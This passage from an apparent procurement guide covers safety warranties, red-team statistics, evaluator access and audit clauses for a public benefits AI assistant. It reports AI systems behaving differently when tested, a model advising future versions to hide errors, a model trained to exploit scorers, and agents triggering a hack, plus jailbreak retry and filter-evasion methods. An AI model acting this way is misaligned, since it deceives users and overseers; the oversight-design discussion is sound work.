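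A single failure in 299 trials doesn't disprove the warranty, since an assistant that fails exactly 1% of the time would average about three failures in that many trials. To show a breach, the agency needs a number of failures that a 1% rate would rarely produce. In 3,000 trials, the same assistant would average 30 failures, with a standard deviation (the typical spread around the average) of √(3,000 × 0.01 × 0.99), or about 5.4. It would fail at least 39 times in slightly more than 6% of such runs, and at least 40 times in about 4.5%. The agency therefore needs at least 40 failures, an observed rate of 1.33%, to reject the claim at the usual 5% level.

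This table shows how the two tests treat assistants of different quality:

| True failure rate | Chance of no failure in 299 trials | Chance of 40 or more failures in 3,000 trials |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 74% | almost none |
| 0.5% | 22% | almost none |
| 1% | 5% | about 4.5% |
| 1.5% | 1% | about 79% |
| 2% | 0.2% | over 99% |

An integrator should be wary of the 299-trial test as a condition of acceptance. An assistant with a true failure rate of 0.5%, half what the contract allows, would still fail that test 78% of the time. A 3,000-trial test is fairer to the integrator. In that test, 20 or fewer failures would support the 1% claim with 95% confidence, and the same assistant would achieve that about nine times in ten.

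A result of 21 to 39 failures neither supports nor contradicts the claim, so the contract has to say who has the burden of proof. The sample clause puts it on the agency, which must show at least 40 failures. Before acceptance, the agency could reverse this by refusing to pay until a test shows 20 or fewer, which is probably the best arrangement for the buyer.

Frequent testing also raises the chance of a false alarm. Over a three-year contract with quarterly tests, an assistant with a true failure rate of exactly 1% would have a more than 40% chance of reaching 40 failures in at least one of the 12 tests. A second test to confirm the result would make a false alarm much less likely. The opposite problem arises when the integrator does the testing and can choose which run to report. Given 20 attempts at the 299-trial test, an assistant that fails 1% of the time has a 64% chance of at least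 one run with no failures, so the contract should count every run.

### What distorts the figure

The calculation assumes that the trials are independent. Suppose the reviewer writes only 300 requests and sends each one ten times. If the assistant gives the same answer to a request every time, those 3,000 trials count as only 300 independent trials. Four bad requests would then produce 40 failures, and an assistant with a true failure rate of 1% would fail the test about 35% of the time. Drawing each request at random from a large pool avoids this problem.

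The warranty covers one attempt per request, but a determined user will try again. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) separates the success rate at one attempt from the rate at *N* attempts, where the attacker succeeds if any attempt works. Two assistants could get the same 1% result in the agency's test but differ under repeated attempts. If every harmful request had a 1% chance of working on each attempt, 9.6% would succeed within ten attempts and 63% within a hundred. If instead 1% of requests always worked and the rest never did, the rate would stay at 1% however often the user tried.

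Real systems fall somewhere in between. *An Empirical Study of Multi-Generation Sampling for Jailbreak Detection* (2026) found that the success rate rose as researchers sampled more answers to each prompt. Much of the rise came between small and moderate numbers of answers, so a contract could ask for a moderate number of attempts without making the test very expensive. That test would need its own threshold, because a system is much less likely to pass with ten attempts per request than with one. In earlier experiments discussed in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025), success rose with the number of attempts along a regular curve, which might help the parties choose the threshold.

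The number of attempts also matters when an agency compares bids. Nguyen and colleagues found that changing the number and arrangement of attempts reversed the ranking of two attack methods. An agency could likewise rank two bidders wrongly if one tested each request once and the other tested it five times.

The choice of requests can change the result as much as the number of attempts can. If half the pool consists of crude requests that any modern model refuses, an assistant that fails on 2% of the harder half still meets a 1% warranty. The agency can set a separate limit for each category, but then it needs enough trials in each one. Ten categories with 299 trials each would take 2,990 requests, about as many as the test in the sample clause. Even then, the result doesn't measure how often the assistant will fail in public use, because applicants who mean no harm will rarely send such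 requests, while a fraudster who finds one that works will keep using it and tell others.

The agency may also not learn that a new model version has made the result out of date. Under OpenAI's 2025 terms, the company could update its services periodically and had to notify customers only if an update materially reduced functionality. A new version that refuses fewer harmful requests might not count as a reduction. The FactSheet form includes a question about whether users can stay on their current model, and the agency could make the integrator's answer a contract term. But the integrator cannot keep a promise to stay on an old version if the developer withdraws it. A duty to test again after each change, as in the sample clause, is easier to keep.

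### Claims about process, and sales talk

Some safety claims are about what the provider does rather than how the system behaves. The integrator might claim that it tests every release before launch, or that an engineer reads each complaint within five days. Test requests cannot verify these claims, so a warranty about a process needs to include an audit right. The warranty should also state the task, how often the provider must do it, who does it and what record they keep.

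A provider can usually accept a process warranty more easily, because it controls its own staff but cannot fully control a language model. In sample terms published by the National Law Review, a legal news site, one option has the provider promise that its training data is "free of any biases", while another has it promise to actively test for biases and remediate them. Hardly any provider could honestly make the first promise about a large dataset. A provider could keep the second promise and still sell a biased system, so a buyer should ask for both a process warranty and a measured limit on failures.

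The integrator can make process promises only about its own work. It may offer to warrant the model developer's testing "to the best of its knowledge", but the agency would then have to prove both what the developer failed to do and what the integrator knew.

Words such as "safe", "trustworthy" and "responsible" are the weakest, even inside a contract. US courts often treat vague praise of this kind as puffery, or sales talk that no reasonable buyer would take as a promise of fact. Similarly, under the Uniform Commercial Code, the model for most states' law on the sale of goods, a seller's mere opinion or praise of the goods creates no warranty. The Code does not clearly cover online services, though courts sometimes borrow its rules for software. One vendor in the FactSheet study promised that its design ensured customers could use AI "safely, responsibly, and ethically", and a court could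 easily read that as puffery. "Refused 2,980 of 3,000 harmful requests in our March test" is a statement of fact, and the vendor's records would show whether it was true. If the integrator wants to keep the word "safe" in its contract with the benefits agency, the agency can define it as passing the tests in the schedules.

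## Access to the model for outside testing

The 1% warranty is only useful if the contract requires the integrator to let the agency's reviewer run the 3,000-request test. The depth of access also determines which safety claims the reviewer can check.

### What each level of access can show

At the shallowest level of access, the reviewer uses the assistant as an applicant would. Researchers call this black-box access because the tester sees only inputs and outputs. It is enough to count harmful answers, and it tests the product the public will use, including its filters, but it reveals little about causes. If the assistant refuses to help forge a payslip, the reviewer cannot tell whether the model declined or a separate filter caught the word "forge". An applicant could get past such a filter by misspelling the word. Models can also behave differently when they recognise a test, so an assistant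 may do better in an obvious test than in real use. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* mentions earlier work with OpenAI in which Apollo Research, a group that evaluates AI models for safety risks, found this difference in behaviour.

The next level raises the limits on the account or switches off some safeguards. Higher limits let the reviewer send thousands of requests quickly without changing the product. Switching off safeguards does change the product, so the agency should still judge the warranty with them on, but comparing the two results shows how much the product's safety depends on them. Suppose the assistant gives harmful answers to 0.5% of the test pool with its filters on and 30% with them off. The filters then prevent almost all of the harmful answers, and the integrator could loosen them in an afternoon. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each relaxed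 some of the safeguards around their models so that the other could test them, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic and OpenAI Evaluate Safety of Each Other’s AI Models*.

Logs and reasoning records help explain an answer. Many models write out intermediate reasoning before they reply, and providers often hide it from customers. With these records, the reviewer could see whether the assistant looked up the income limit or guessed it. Reasoning records can also reveal conduct that doesn't show in the final answer. UA.News reports that OpenAI found GPT-5.6 Sol, during training, began leaving instructions that advised future versions to hide errors from users. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI have already given METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, access to their most capable internal models and the models' raw reasoning for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*.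 However, a model's written reasoning can omit what actually produced the answer. Logs of live conversations also contain applicants' personal data, so the agency has to decide which ones the reviewer may open.

Fine-tuning means training a model further on a small set of chosen examples. It can show whether a model lacks a dangerous ability or has only learned to refuse to use it. If a model writes working malware after a few hundred training examples, it probably already had the ability. Applicants cannot retrain the benefits assistant, so this test reveals little about the risk in everyday use. The test matters more if the integrator fine-tunes the model for its own product, because even harmless training data can weaken the safeguards that the developer tested.

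The deepest level of access covers the model's weights (the learned numbers that define it) and its activations (the values it computes while processing a request). In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argued that this "white-box" access allows stronger attacks and a better understanding of the model. They also wanted auditors to see the training data, code and internal test results. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) compared levels of access in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. They trained a model to exploit errors in the automated scorers that developers use in training, then asked four teams to work out what was wrong with it. Three teams had the weights and the training data, and all three found the hidden objective. The fourth could only send requests to the model, and it failed. This was one artificial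 case, and it does not show whether the weights or the data helped more.

Even full access may not answer the largest questions. Cotra (2026) points out in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that researchers have no settled way to measure whether a powerful system might try to undermine human control, and that training may just teach models to do well on the benchmarks.

The benefits agency needs much less access. It could answer most of its questions through ordinary use with raised limits, a comparison with the filters off, and reasoning records for the test requests. If the integrator rents the model from a developer, it could not grant the deepest level of access. If the developer has published the model's weights, the reviewer can download them and needs the integrator only for access to the surrounding product.

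### When the terms of service forbid the test

If the model developer's terms forbid attempts to bypass safeguards, as OpenAI's 2025 terms did, the developer can close the reviewer's account. It might also sue for breach of contract or under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the US law against unauthorised access to computers. Since 2022, the Justice Department's policy has been not to prosecute good-faith security research under that Act. The policy does not stop a company from suing, and testing whether a model gives wrong benefits advice may not count as security research.

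*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) proposes that developers promise not to sue researchers who test their models in good faith and follow rules on disclosing what they find (a legal safe harbour). Developers would also protect these researchers' accounts from suspension (a technical safe harbour). The paper argues that existing research access programmes are a poor substitute because the companies choose who takes part. In October 2024 the Librarian of Congress declined to exempt AI safety research of this kind from the US ban on breaking digital locks.

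In September 2026 more than 200 researchers, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, signed a letter calling for broad access, independent control of findings and protection from retaliation, according to *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, a Reuters report in The Indian Express. The White House accord signed that month promises independent evaluation but does not specify how evaluators should carry it out. Hatheway (2026), in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, notes that organisations without a relationship with a developer often cannot get full access to models and training data.

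A buyer can create a limited safe harbour by contract. The integrator can promise not to suspend the reviewer's accounts or sue over agreed tests, but it cannot promise this on the model developer's behalf. The developer's written consent should therefore name the reviewer, who signed neither contract and may otherwise have no right to enforce that consent.

### What developers have agreed with evaluators

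The best recent examples to follow in an access clause are agreements between AI developers and the outside evaluators who test their models. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) announced "employee-like access" for a team from METR. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that six METR staff have company hardware, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. The access excludes customer data, legally privileged information and the models' architecture.

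The publication terms are the most useful part for a buyer. Anthropic cannot veto a METR report, but it can require redactions in narrow, predefined categories. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it does not reveal the information, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, opens with a notice that Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and that METR could disclose whether Anthropic had done so and whether its findings depended on the missing material. That redaction right is much broader, so a buyer should copy the narrower October wording. METR still published a disagreement, accepting that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low but saying it thought the models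 might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

Anthropic offers weaker terms to other evaluators. NDTV reports that an evaluator at the lowest tier does a narrow investigation and needs the company's approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is at that tier while it reviews the chemical and biological weapons chapter of an Anthropic risk report. A developer may reasonably start with such terms for an evaluator it does not yet know. A buyer could not accept them, because the provider would then control the evidence that its own warranty is false.

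OpenAI announced its agreements a month later in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It chose the research groups METR, Apollo, Transluce and Goodfire. They can publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. Apollo has disclosed the most about its terms. Six of its researchers will spend four months inside the company, examining among other things whether training gave models a reason to subvert their safeguards. UA.News reports that they will get relevant code and datasets, as well as the results of training runs with the available reasoning records, and will be able to query unfinished versions of models. OpenAI can withhold material for security, intellectual property or technical reasons, but not merely because it is unfavourable.

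The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes further terms from Apollo's announcement. OpenAI may ask for redactions of confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion. Apollo can then explain how the redactions limit its findings. Apollo cannot publish claims made by OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally confirms them or Apollo can establish them independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm a claim, Apollo can disclose the refusal.

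Critics consider this much less than the "employee-like access" that Sam Altman promised in September. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four groups seem to be allowed to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages, according to WXPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such assessments and that evaluators can ask to speak to more staff. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objected that in many cases OpenAI approves the evaluation team members. If the integrator could approve the agency's testers, it could reject the ones most likely to find a fault.

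An evaluator also has reason to stay on good terms with a developer that can decline to invite it back. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, investigated an incident in which OpenAI's agents set off a hack of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI redacted non-public information from the two groups' report. The Indian Express reports that the groups stood by their findings but admitted that the risk of deterring developers from inviting outside evaluators had shaped their judgement calls in drafting and redacting the report.

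When the customer holds the right, the provider must provide access and cannot withdraw it because the last report was embarrassing. The customer chooses the reviewer, sets the questions and can treat a refusal as a breach. However, the right normally covers only the product the customer bought, so the benefits agency could not inspect a developer's training runs as Apollo can. The customer may also want to keep bad results quiet to protect its own reputation, especially if it is an agency that has moved thousands of families onto the assistant. That is a good reason to let the reviewer publish at least a summary.

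### The terms of an access clause

Using these agreements, the agency could draft a clause like this:

> The provider will let the reviewer test the release and configuration in Schedule A, with content filters on and, if the reviewer asks, off. It will supply the model's reasoning records for every test request. Access starts 20 working days before acceptance and 10 working days before any change to Schedule A. The provider will supply up to 40,000 requests a year without charge. It will not suspend the reviewer's accounts or bring any claim over tests that this clause permits. Before the first test, it will obtain the same promise from the model developer, addressed to the reviewer by name. The reviewer will report any serious flaw to the buyer and the provider within one working day, and for 30 days will not publish details that would help someone exploit it. The provider may redact only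 information listed in Schedule C, and never from the buyer's copy. The reviewer may say that the provider has made redactions and explain how they affect the reviewer's conclusions.

Schedule A ensures that the reviewer tests the version in use. Developers often give evaluators an earlier version. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that surveys AI companies on safety, that outside assessors of its o3 model had received early checkpoints (versions saved during training) as well as the final launch candidates. If an agency's reviewer saw only a checkpoint, the agency would need a new test before accepting the finished product.

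The integrator can keep the 10-day promise for its own changes by running a new version in a separate test environment before applicants see it. If the model developer replaces the model without notice, the agency needs the right to test the new one immediately or go back to staff-only processing. In *The urban right to AI*, a doctoral thesis on AI in public space, Mushkani (2026) similarly argues that cities should recommission systems periodically rather than approve them once.

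The limit of 40,000 requests is based on the sample sizes in the warranty. Four quarterly tests of 3,000 requests, each run once with the filters on and once with them off, use 24,000. Two more full tests after updates use another 12,000, which leaves 4,000 in reserve. A test that allows ten attempts per request would need far more, so the agency should choose its test method before it sets the request limit.

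The clause also needs a deadline for handing over records. METR and Redwood planned two days at OpenAI for the Hugging Face investigation but needed six days over three visits. They received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after they pointed out gaps in the data. The agency can require the integrator to confirm that the records are complete, and can extend the reviewer's time by a day for each day the records are late.

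The 30-day embargo gives the integrator time to repair a flaw. If the reviewer finds a prompt that opens another family's file, publishing it immediately could help a thief. According to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI's principles for outside assessors also include time to fix findings before publication. The period should be fixed, because an embargo that lasts "until the provider has repaired the flaw" lets a slow provider keep the flaw secret indefinitely. The embargo should restrict only what the reviewer publishes, so that the agency can switch off the assistant or warn the affected families at once.

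Reuters saw a type of contract that AI companies use with evaluators, which can bar evaluators from publishing confidential information without the company's consent. If "confidential information" includes everything the reviewer learns during the test, the integrator can block almost any finding. Schedule C should therefore list specific items, such as the integrator's source code and the wording of its standing instructions. A public agency also cannot promise more secrecy than its public records law allows, so the reviewer should put protected details in a separate annex that the agency can ask to withhold.

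The buyer's copy of the test report has to be complete. In a pilot at OpenAI last summer, METR and Redwood gave the company a 61-page report but agreed to publish only a broad summary, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*. They could not independently disclose which parts OpenAI had redacted. If the agency negotiated a test on similar terms, it would know less about the results than the integrator.

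### Trade secrets, security and cost

Providers have good reasons to limit deep access. AI companies worry that evaluators could take proprietary information to competitors, The Indian Express reports. Companies and evaluators discussed having employees watch the evaluators at work and preventing evaluators from working at two companies at once. But the same information can be both a trade secret and evidence of risk. A list of training data might reveal a costly research method and also explain why a model gives bad advice.

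A secure room solves part of this. In the summer pilot, OpenAI staff accompanied the researchers on site, and the researchers used company devices that stayed in the building. Casper and colleagues also suggested letting auditors run analyses on a model remotely without receiving a copy of its weights. The integrator has much less reason to demand a secure room for ordinary testing, which exposes little that a paying customer could not see.

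Secure rooms also create a problem for the reviewer, because the provider may be able to read the secret test requests on its own machines. Even when the reviewer works elsewhere, a hosted service will log the requests. The contract can forbid the integrator and the model developer from using the requests for training or tuning, and the reviewer can write new requests for each test.

Attackers can also target reviewers. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole one of its access keys in March and used up a large amount of credit on public models, and that others probed its systems in May. It believes neither group reached sensitive information, but it treated both incidents as near misses and spent more on security. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes simpler precautions, such as a codename for each unreleased model and restricted copies of the code for each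 evaluation. A county office could copy the codenames, but would probably be safer hiring a reviewer that already has the other protections.

For a black-box test, staff time usually costs more than computing. At an assumed two cents a request, 3,000 requests cost $60. Checking 60 flagged answers and 300 randomly chosen ones, at five minutes each, takes a person 30 hours. Having AI read the answers saves time but adds errors. METR and Redwood relied heavily on AI agents for the Hugging Face investigation because they had so much material. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the researchers, later wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or hard to understand, according to Mother Jones.

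Testing with deep access costs far more. A team like Apollo's, with six people working for four months, would cost $360,000 at an assumed $15,000 per person per month, or 18% of the benefits agency's annual fee for the assistant. If 20 agencies using the same model shared one review team, each would pay $18,000.

Pooling would also give the reviewer some independence from the companies it examines. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reports that Anthropic will pay the consultancy Accenture to embed evaluators inside the company, although Anthropic thinks pooled or government funding would be better. The GovAI Coalition, which already collects vendors' disclosures for hundreds of public bodies, could be one place to organise a shared review. The agencies would have to agree on a common test pool and on who may see the report. Each would still need its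 own smaller test, because the shared review would not cover its local eligibility rules or the files its assistant can open.

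## The right to audit the provider

An audit lets the benefits agency check the integrator's promises to test every release before launch and to have an engineer read each complaint within five days. To check the first promise, a reviewer compares each release's launch date with the date on its test report. A report dated three days after launch proves a breach, even if the release worked well.

Checking the second promise takes more work. The reviewer draws a random sample from the integrator's complaint log. If the engineers read 5% of complaints late, a sample of 59 has a 95% chance of containing at least one late case. The log may also omit some complaints, so the reviewer then picks complaints from the agency's own files and looks for each one in the log. Neither check is reliable if the integrator chooses the sample. Interviews can clarify the records, for example by revealing that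 "read" in the log only means that a script opened the message.

### Article 20 of the EU model clauses

Article 20 of the European Commission's *Model contractual clauses for the public procurement of High-Risk AI* (2025) sets out a complete audit right in seven paragraphs that any buyer can copy. A public buyer attaches the clauses to its main contract as a schedule. Their use is voluntary, and the Commission calls them a working document that does not reflect its official position.

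Under Article 20.1, the provider must supply all the information needed to demonstrate compliance as soon as the buyer asks. The buyer does not have to start a formal audit or give a reason. Other articles require the provider to have records that the buyer can request. The provider must document the risks it found and the tests it ran (Article 2), keep the system's automatic logs for the length of the contract if it controls them (Article 5), and put its quality procedures in writing, including how often it tests (Article 10).

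Article 20.2 requires the provider, during an audit, to cooperate with the buyer or anyone acting for it, explain its risk management, make staff available for interviews and open its premises. It sets no notice period and does not mention subcontractors. In the benefits example, it would give a reviewer access to the integrator's office but not the model developer's.

Under Article 20.3, the buyer writes an audit report, or has someone write it, and sets a reasonable deadline for repairs. A provider that misses the deadline is in default automatically, so the buyer does not have to send the further formal notice that some European legal systems would otherwise require. The report covers compliance with the whole agreement, but the duty to repair applies only if the provider breaches its obligations "under this article", which read literally means the audit article alone. A provider that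 refused interviews would have to fix that by the deadline, but one that had skipped its bias tests could argue that the deadline did not apply. Article 13 separately requires the provider to correct any failure to meet the clauses "immediately", but it has no automatic default. A buyer can extend the repair duty to the whole agreement by changing "this article" to "the Agreement".

Article 20.4 lets the buyer publish the report's conclusions and gives the provider no right to redact them. Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI have not obtained terms this strong.

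Article 20.5 allows one audit per calendar year, and one for any "Substantial Modification". That term excludes changes the provider foresaw in its first conformity assessment, its formal check that the system meets the clauses. A provider that lists future model upgrades there may be able to replace the model without triggering an audit. Incidents do not trigger one either. If the agency carried out its audit in February and the assistant revealed a family's file in June, the agency would have to wait until January for the next audit and rely on written requests in the meantime.

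Article 20.6 lets the buyer use an independent auditor for all or part of the work, but does not define independence. Under Article 20.7, the buyer pays that auditor and also pays the provider a reasonable fee for its own costs. The buyer owes no fee if the audit finds that the provider failed to perform its obligations. The clause does not say how serious the failure must be, so one outdated document could cost the provider its whole fee, which gives both sides a reason to fight over trivial findings. The provider may not suspend its work during a dispute about the fee.

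### The light version and the blank annexes

The Commission also publishes a light version for systems that the AI Act does not class as high-risk. Slaughter and May's *Commission updates model contractual clauses for AI procurement* notes that it omits the audit right, along with the duties on quality management, conformity assessment and the public register of AI systems. The Finnish text of the light version, issued in June 2025, keeps part of Article 20 (European Commission, 2025). The provider must still supply compliance information on request and correct any failure to meet the clauses. A buyer could therefore ask for the test reports, but it could not interview the engineer who signed them or check whether the provider had withheld others.

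Albert Sanchez-Graells, a scholar of procurement law, expected most purchases to use the light version. He warned in 2023 that buyers who did not know the longer text would leave important duties out. Corrective action was one of the duties missing then. The 2025 text includes it but still omits the audit right. A buyer can add Article 20 back, though a provider may object that the law does not require it for a low-risk system.

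Sanchez-Graells's main criticism applies to the full version of the EU model clauses too. *No meaningful progress on EU model clauses for AI procurement* uses the example of Article 8, which requires the system to reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy but leaves the actual level to Annex G, which contains only an instruction to describe it. He calls the article "an empty shell". He expects that providers will end up filling in the blanks, because few public buyers have the skill, and that buyers will then overestimate the protection the clauses give them. In 2025 he asked for a library of worked-out options for each annex. He would also give an independent authority the power to approve public purchases of AI and to certify the standards behind them.

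The blank annexes weaken the audit as well, because an auditor compares what happened with what the contract required. If Annex G is empty, the auditor can report that the assistant answers 84% of eligibility questions correctly but cannot call that a breach. The blank annexes do less harm to the duties about process. Article 10 requires written test procedures, and an auditor can check without the annexes whether staff followed them. But the provider writes those procedures, and under Article 11 it also carries out its own conformity assessment. If the procedures require only one short test a year, the provider will pass easily. The buyer should read the procedures before it signs and attach them to the contract, so that the provider cannot later replace them with easier ones.

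### A fuller audit clause

The benefits agency could fill the gaps in Article 20 with wording such as this:

> The buyer may audit the provider once a year, and again after a failed test, a serious incident or a change to Schedule A. The buyer will give 15 working days' notice, or two after a serious incident. From the day of the notice, the provider will preserve all relevant records. The audit covers every record, system, employee and site that the provider uses to build, test, change or support the assistant. The provider will obtain the same rights for the buyer from its subcontractors, or tell the buyer before signing which ones refuse. The buyer chooses the reviewer, who must not have worked for the provider or a direct competitor in the past 24 months. The reviewer chooses which records to sample and may interview staff without their managers. The provider may comment on a draft report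 within 10 working days. The provider will correct each breach within 30 days, and the reviewer will check the correction. The buyer pays for the audit unless it reveals a material breach. If the provider withholds access for more than five working days, the buyer may suspend payment, and after 30 days it may end the contract.

**Notice.** The integrator needs some warning to gather records and make its engineers available, but fifteen working days also gives it time to write a test report that should already exist. The duty to preserve records helps guard against this, and the reviewer can compare a report's date with the file's creation date.

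Limiting the **scope** of an audit is the most effective way for a provider to weaken it without refusing it. The integrator may offer access to "records relevant to information security", which would exclude the complaint log, or to "records that the provider considers relevant", which would let it decide what the reviewer sees. It can fairly ask to exclude other customers' data and its lawyers' advice. To protect trade secrets, the reviewer can sign a confidentiality agreement that covers only the items in Schedule C, the list that already governs redactions from test reports, as long as the reviewer may still tell the buyer everything.

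The ban on reviewers from competitors answers the integrator's most reasonable objection without giving it a veto over the agency's choice.

An audit of 20 working days at an assumed $1,500 a day would cost $30,000, or 1.5% of the $2 million annual fee. The integrator also has to spend staff time on it, and a small firm may ask for the fee that the EU clauses provide for. Under the sample clause, only a material breach shifts the cost to the integrator, so a late signature would not.

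Large model developers will often refuse the subcontractor sentence because they have little reason to admit auditors sent by a customer's customer. The agency would at least learn of the refusal before signing, and could instead ask the integrator what evidence it holds about the model.

When an audit is refused, the agency needs a remedy that does not require proof of loss. An agency that cannot see the complaint log cannot show what it lost by not having that information, so an ordinary claim for damages might recover almost nothing. Suspending payment puts pressure on the integrator without that proof.

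### Where the law makes audit rights compulsory

The European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, prescribes terms that banks, insurers and other financial firms must include in their contracts with technology suppliers. Article 30 sets additional requirements for services that support a "critical or important" function, such as processing payments. Contracts for these services must give the firm, a third party it appoints, and its regulator "unrestricted rights of access, inspection and audit". The auditor may copy documents on site if they are critical to the provider's operations. Other contracts and policies may not impede these rights, so a provider cannot grant an audit in the main agreement and then restrict it in its standard terms.

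DORA also requires the firm to decide in advance, according to the risk, how often it will audit and what it will cover. If the service is technically complex, the firm must verify that its auditors have the necessary skills. It must also be able to end the contract for a significant breach or for evidence of weakness in how the provider manages technology risk.

A cloud company that refused audits to every bank and insurer in the EU would lose all their contracts for critical services, because none of them could lawfully sign. The benefits agency has less leverage because no such rule applies to it.

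Even an "unrestricted" audit right has limits. Article 30 lets the parties agree on another level of assurance if an audit would affect other customers' rights, which matters when many customers share the same machines. The right can also conflict with other laws. *DORA 134*, a question to EU regulators published by EIOPA, the EU's insurance and pensions supervisor, cites a Finnish telecoms law that forbids operators to open certain data to customers. EIOPA rejected the question because its answering service does not handle challenges to the law itself, so the conflict remains.

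These rules are starting to affect AI developers. The EU's financial supervisors issued a statement on frontier models on 31 July 2026. It creates no new duties for AI companies, but Mondaq's *Frontier AI And DORA* expects banks to ask them questions that go beyond data centre security: how they govern model development, how their models fail, and which subcontractors they depend on.

### Pooled audits

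If 40 banks that buy cloud computing from Amazon each sent auditors for two weeks a year, Amazon would host 80 weeks of audits, most of them on the same controls. Pooled audits avoid this duplication by having several customers appoint one team, agree on its questions and share the report. The European Union's detailed rules under DORA, adopted in March 2024, expressly permit them.

The best-known pool is the Collaborative Cloud Audit Group, an association of European financial institutions. In *Agile with compliance*, a talk published by the software company HashiCorp, a speaker from the exchange operator Deutsche Börse described how the group began. When Deutsche Börse first asked an American cloud firm for a full audit, the request was "not compatible with their culture". Workshops with the cloud companies and the German regulator followed, and then a joint group that has grown to more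 than 40 institutions. Deutsche Börse considered itself too small to audit a company like Microsoft alone.

The large cloud companies now accept these audits as routine. Google Cloud's 2020 audit was entirely remote, according to Urbas (2021), in *Earning customer trust through a pandemic*. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, describes its pooled audit as annual. In the 2024 round, the auditors did fieldwork at one site in Europe and one in North America, according to *AWS successfully completes CCAG 2024 pooled audit with European financial institutions* (2025). Using the Cloud Controls Matrix, a standard list of security controls, they examined data protection, incident response, access controls and the ability to keep services running.

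AWS shares the audit results only with the participants and their regulators, so it is hard for outsiders to judge how well the audits work. They can't see how many defects the auditors found or how quickly AWS fixed them. In a comment that AWS published as praise, the auditors thanked its assurance team for advocating their audit rights inside the company and for "exercising constant pressure for the timely delivery of information". If a pool of regulated banks needed help from inside the company to get its documents on time, a county office with the same clause can expect to wait longer.

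DORA supplements pooled audits with direct supervision. On 18 November 2025, EU supervisors designated 19 technology suppliers as critical, including AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft. PwC Legal's *ESAs Publish First List Of Critical ICT Third-party Providers Under DORA* explains that supervisors can inspect these companies and require repair plans, and that national authorities can ultimately make banks stop using a service. *Risk managers question US reach of Dora third-party list* (Clancy and Pielichata, 2026) reports doubts about how much control this gives regulators over American cloud companies, some of which are on the list only through EU subsidiaries.

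The list contains no company that mainly develops AI models. Ireland's central bank expects one to join "sooner rather than later", and the official who directs the joint oversight said AI companies were interested, according to CNA's *AI companies will likely come under EU financial supervision, regulators say*.

Public agencies that share a model review could also share audits, without waiting for a new law. Each agency's contract would need a term that counts an audit by a joint team as that agency's annual audit. The team could examine the work the provider does for all its customers, such as release testing and incident handling.

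### What a certificate leaves out

Many providers would rather show a certificate than be audited. Wall writes in *EU model contractual clauses for AI procurement* that a provider could meet the EU clauses' quality management duty by agreeing to keep its certification to ISO 9001, a general standard for quality management. Certificates are cheap for the buyer, and a provider can send the same one to many customers. However, ISO 9001 applies to any kind of business, so certification shows that a company has a system for managing quality and follows it, but not how often the benefits assistant invents an eligibility rule.

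Reports on security controls have the same gap. A cloud company can pass an audit on access controls while a model on its servers gives harmful answers. ISO 42001 is more relevant because it covers how an organisation manages AI, but it does not cover how a particular model behaves. The provider also usually chooses which products and offices a certificate covers, so a buyer may receive a genuine certificate that does not cover what it bought.

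The EU's detailed rules under DORA handle this problem well. For critical functions, a financial firm may use certificates and the provider's own audit reports only under eight conditions, and it may not rely on them alone over time. The most useful conditions for an AI buyer are that the certificate covers the systems and key controls the firm itself has identified, that the auditors tested whether those controls work in practice, and that the certificate is not obsolete. The firm must also have a contractual right to request a change of scope, and it must keep the right to carry out its own audits and pooled audits.

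The benefits agency could copy these conditions almost unchanged. Its list of key controls might include testing before release, reviewing complaints and approving changes to the content filters. If the integrator's certificate omits the filters, the agency can accept it for the other controls and send a reviewer to check the filters. That would cut the cost of an audit considerably.

### Who could do the work

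The agency's internal auditors understand public spending and know how to sample records, but may not know what a proper model test looks like. Accounting firms have audit discipline and insurance, and the largest can hire AI specialists, but a firm's consulting arm may also sell AI systems. Research groups such as METR and Apollo have the technical knowledge, but they are small and busy with the most advanced models. A team of one internal auditor and one hired specialist would probably suit a $2 million contract best.

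An auditor's other business roles can conflict with its audit work. Accenture is on the EU's list of critical suppliers to the financial sector, and Anthropic has said it will pay the firm to embed evaluators. A buyer that hired Accenture to audit an integrator might find that the two compete for the same contracts.

Governor Newsom signed California's two laws on AI verifiers and auditors on 9 September 2026, and Mondaq sets out their terms. From 1 January 2029, AB 1405 bars anyone in California from selling or conducting a "covered" AI audit without registering with the state. An audit is covered if it assesses internal controls that an AI system needs to comply with state law. A check on purely contractual promises may therefore fall outside the law, though an agency could still require a registered auditor.

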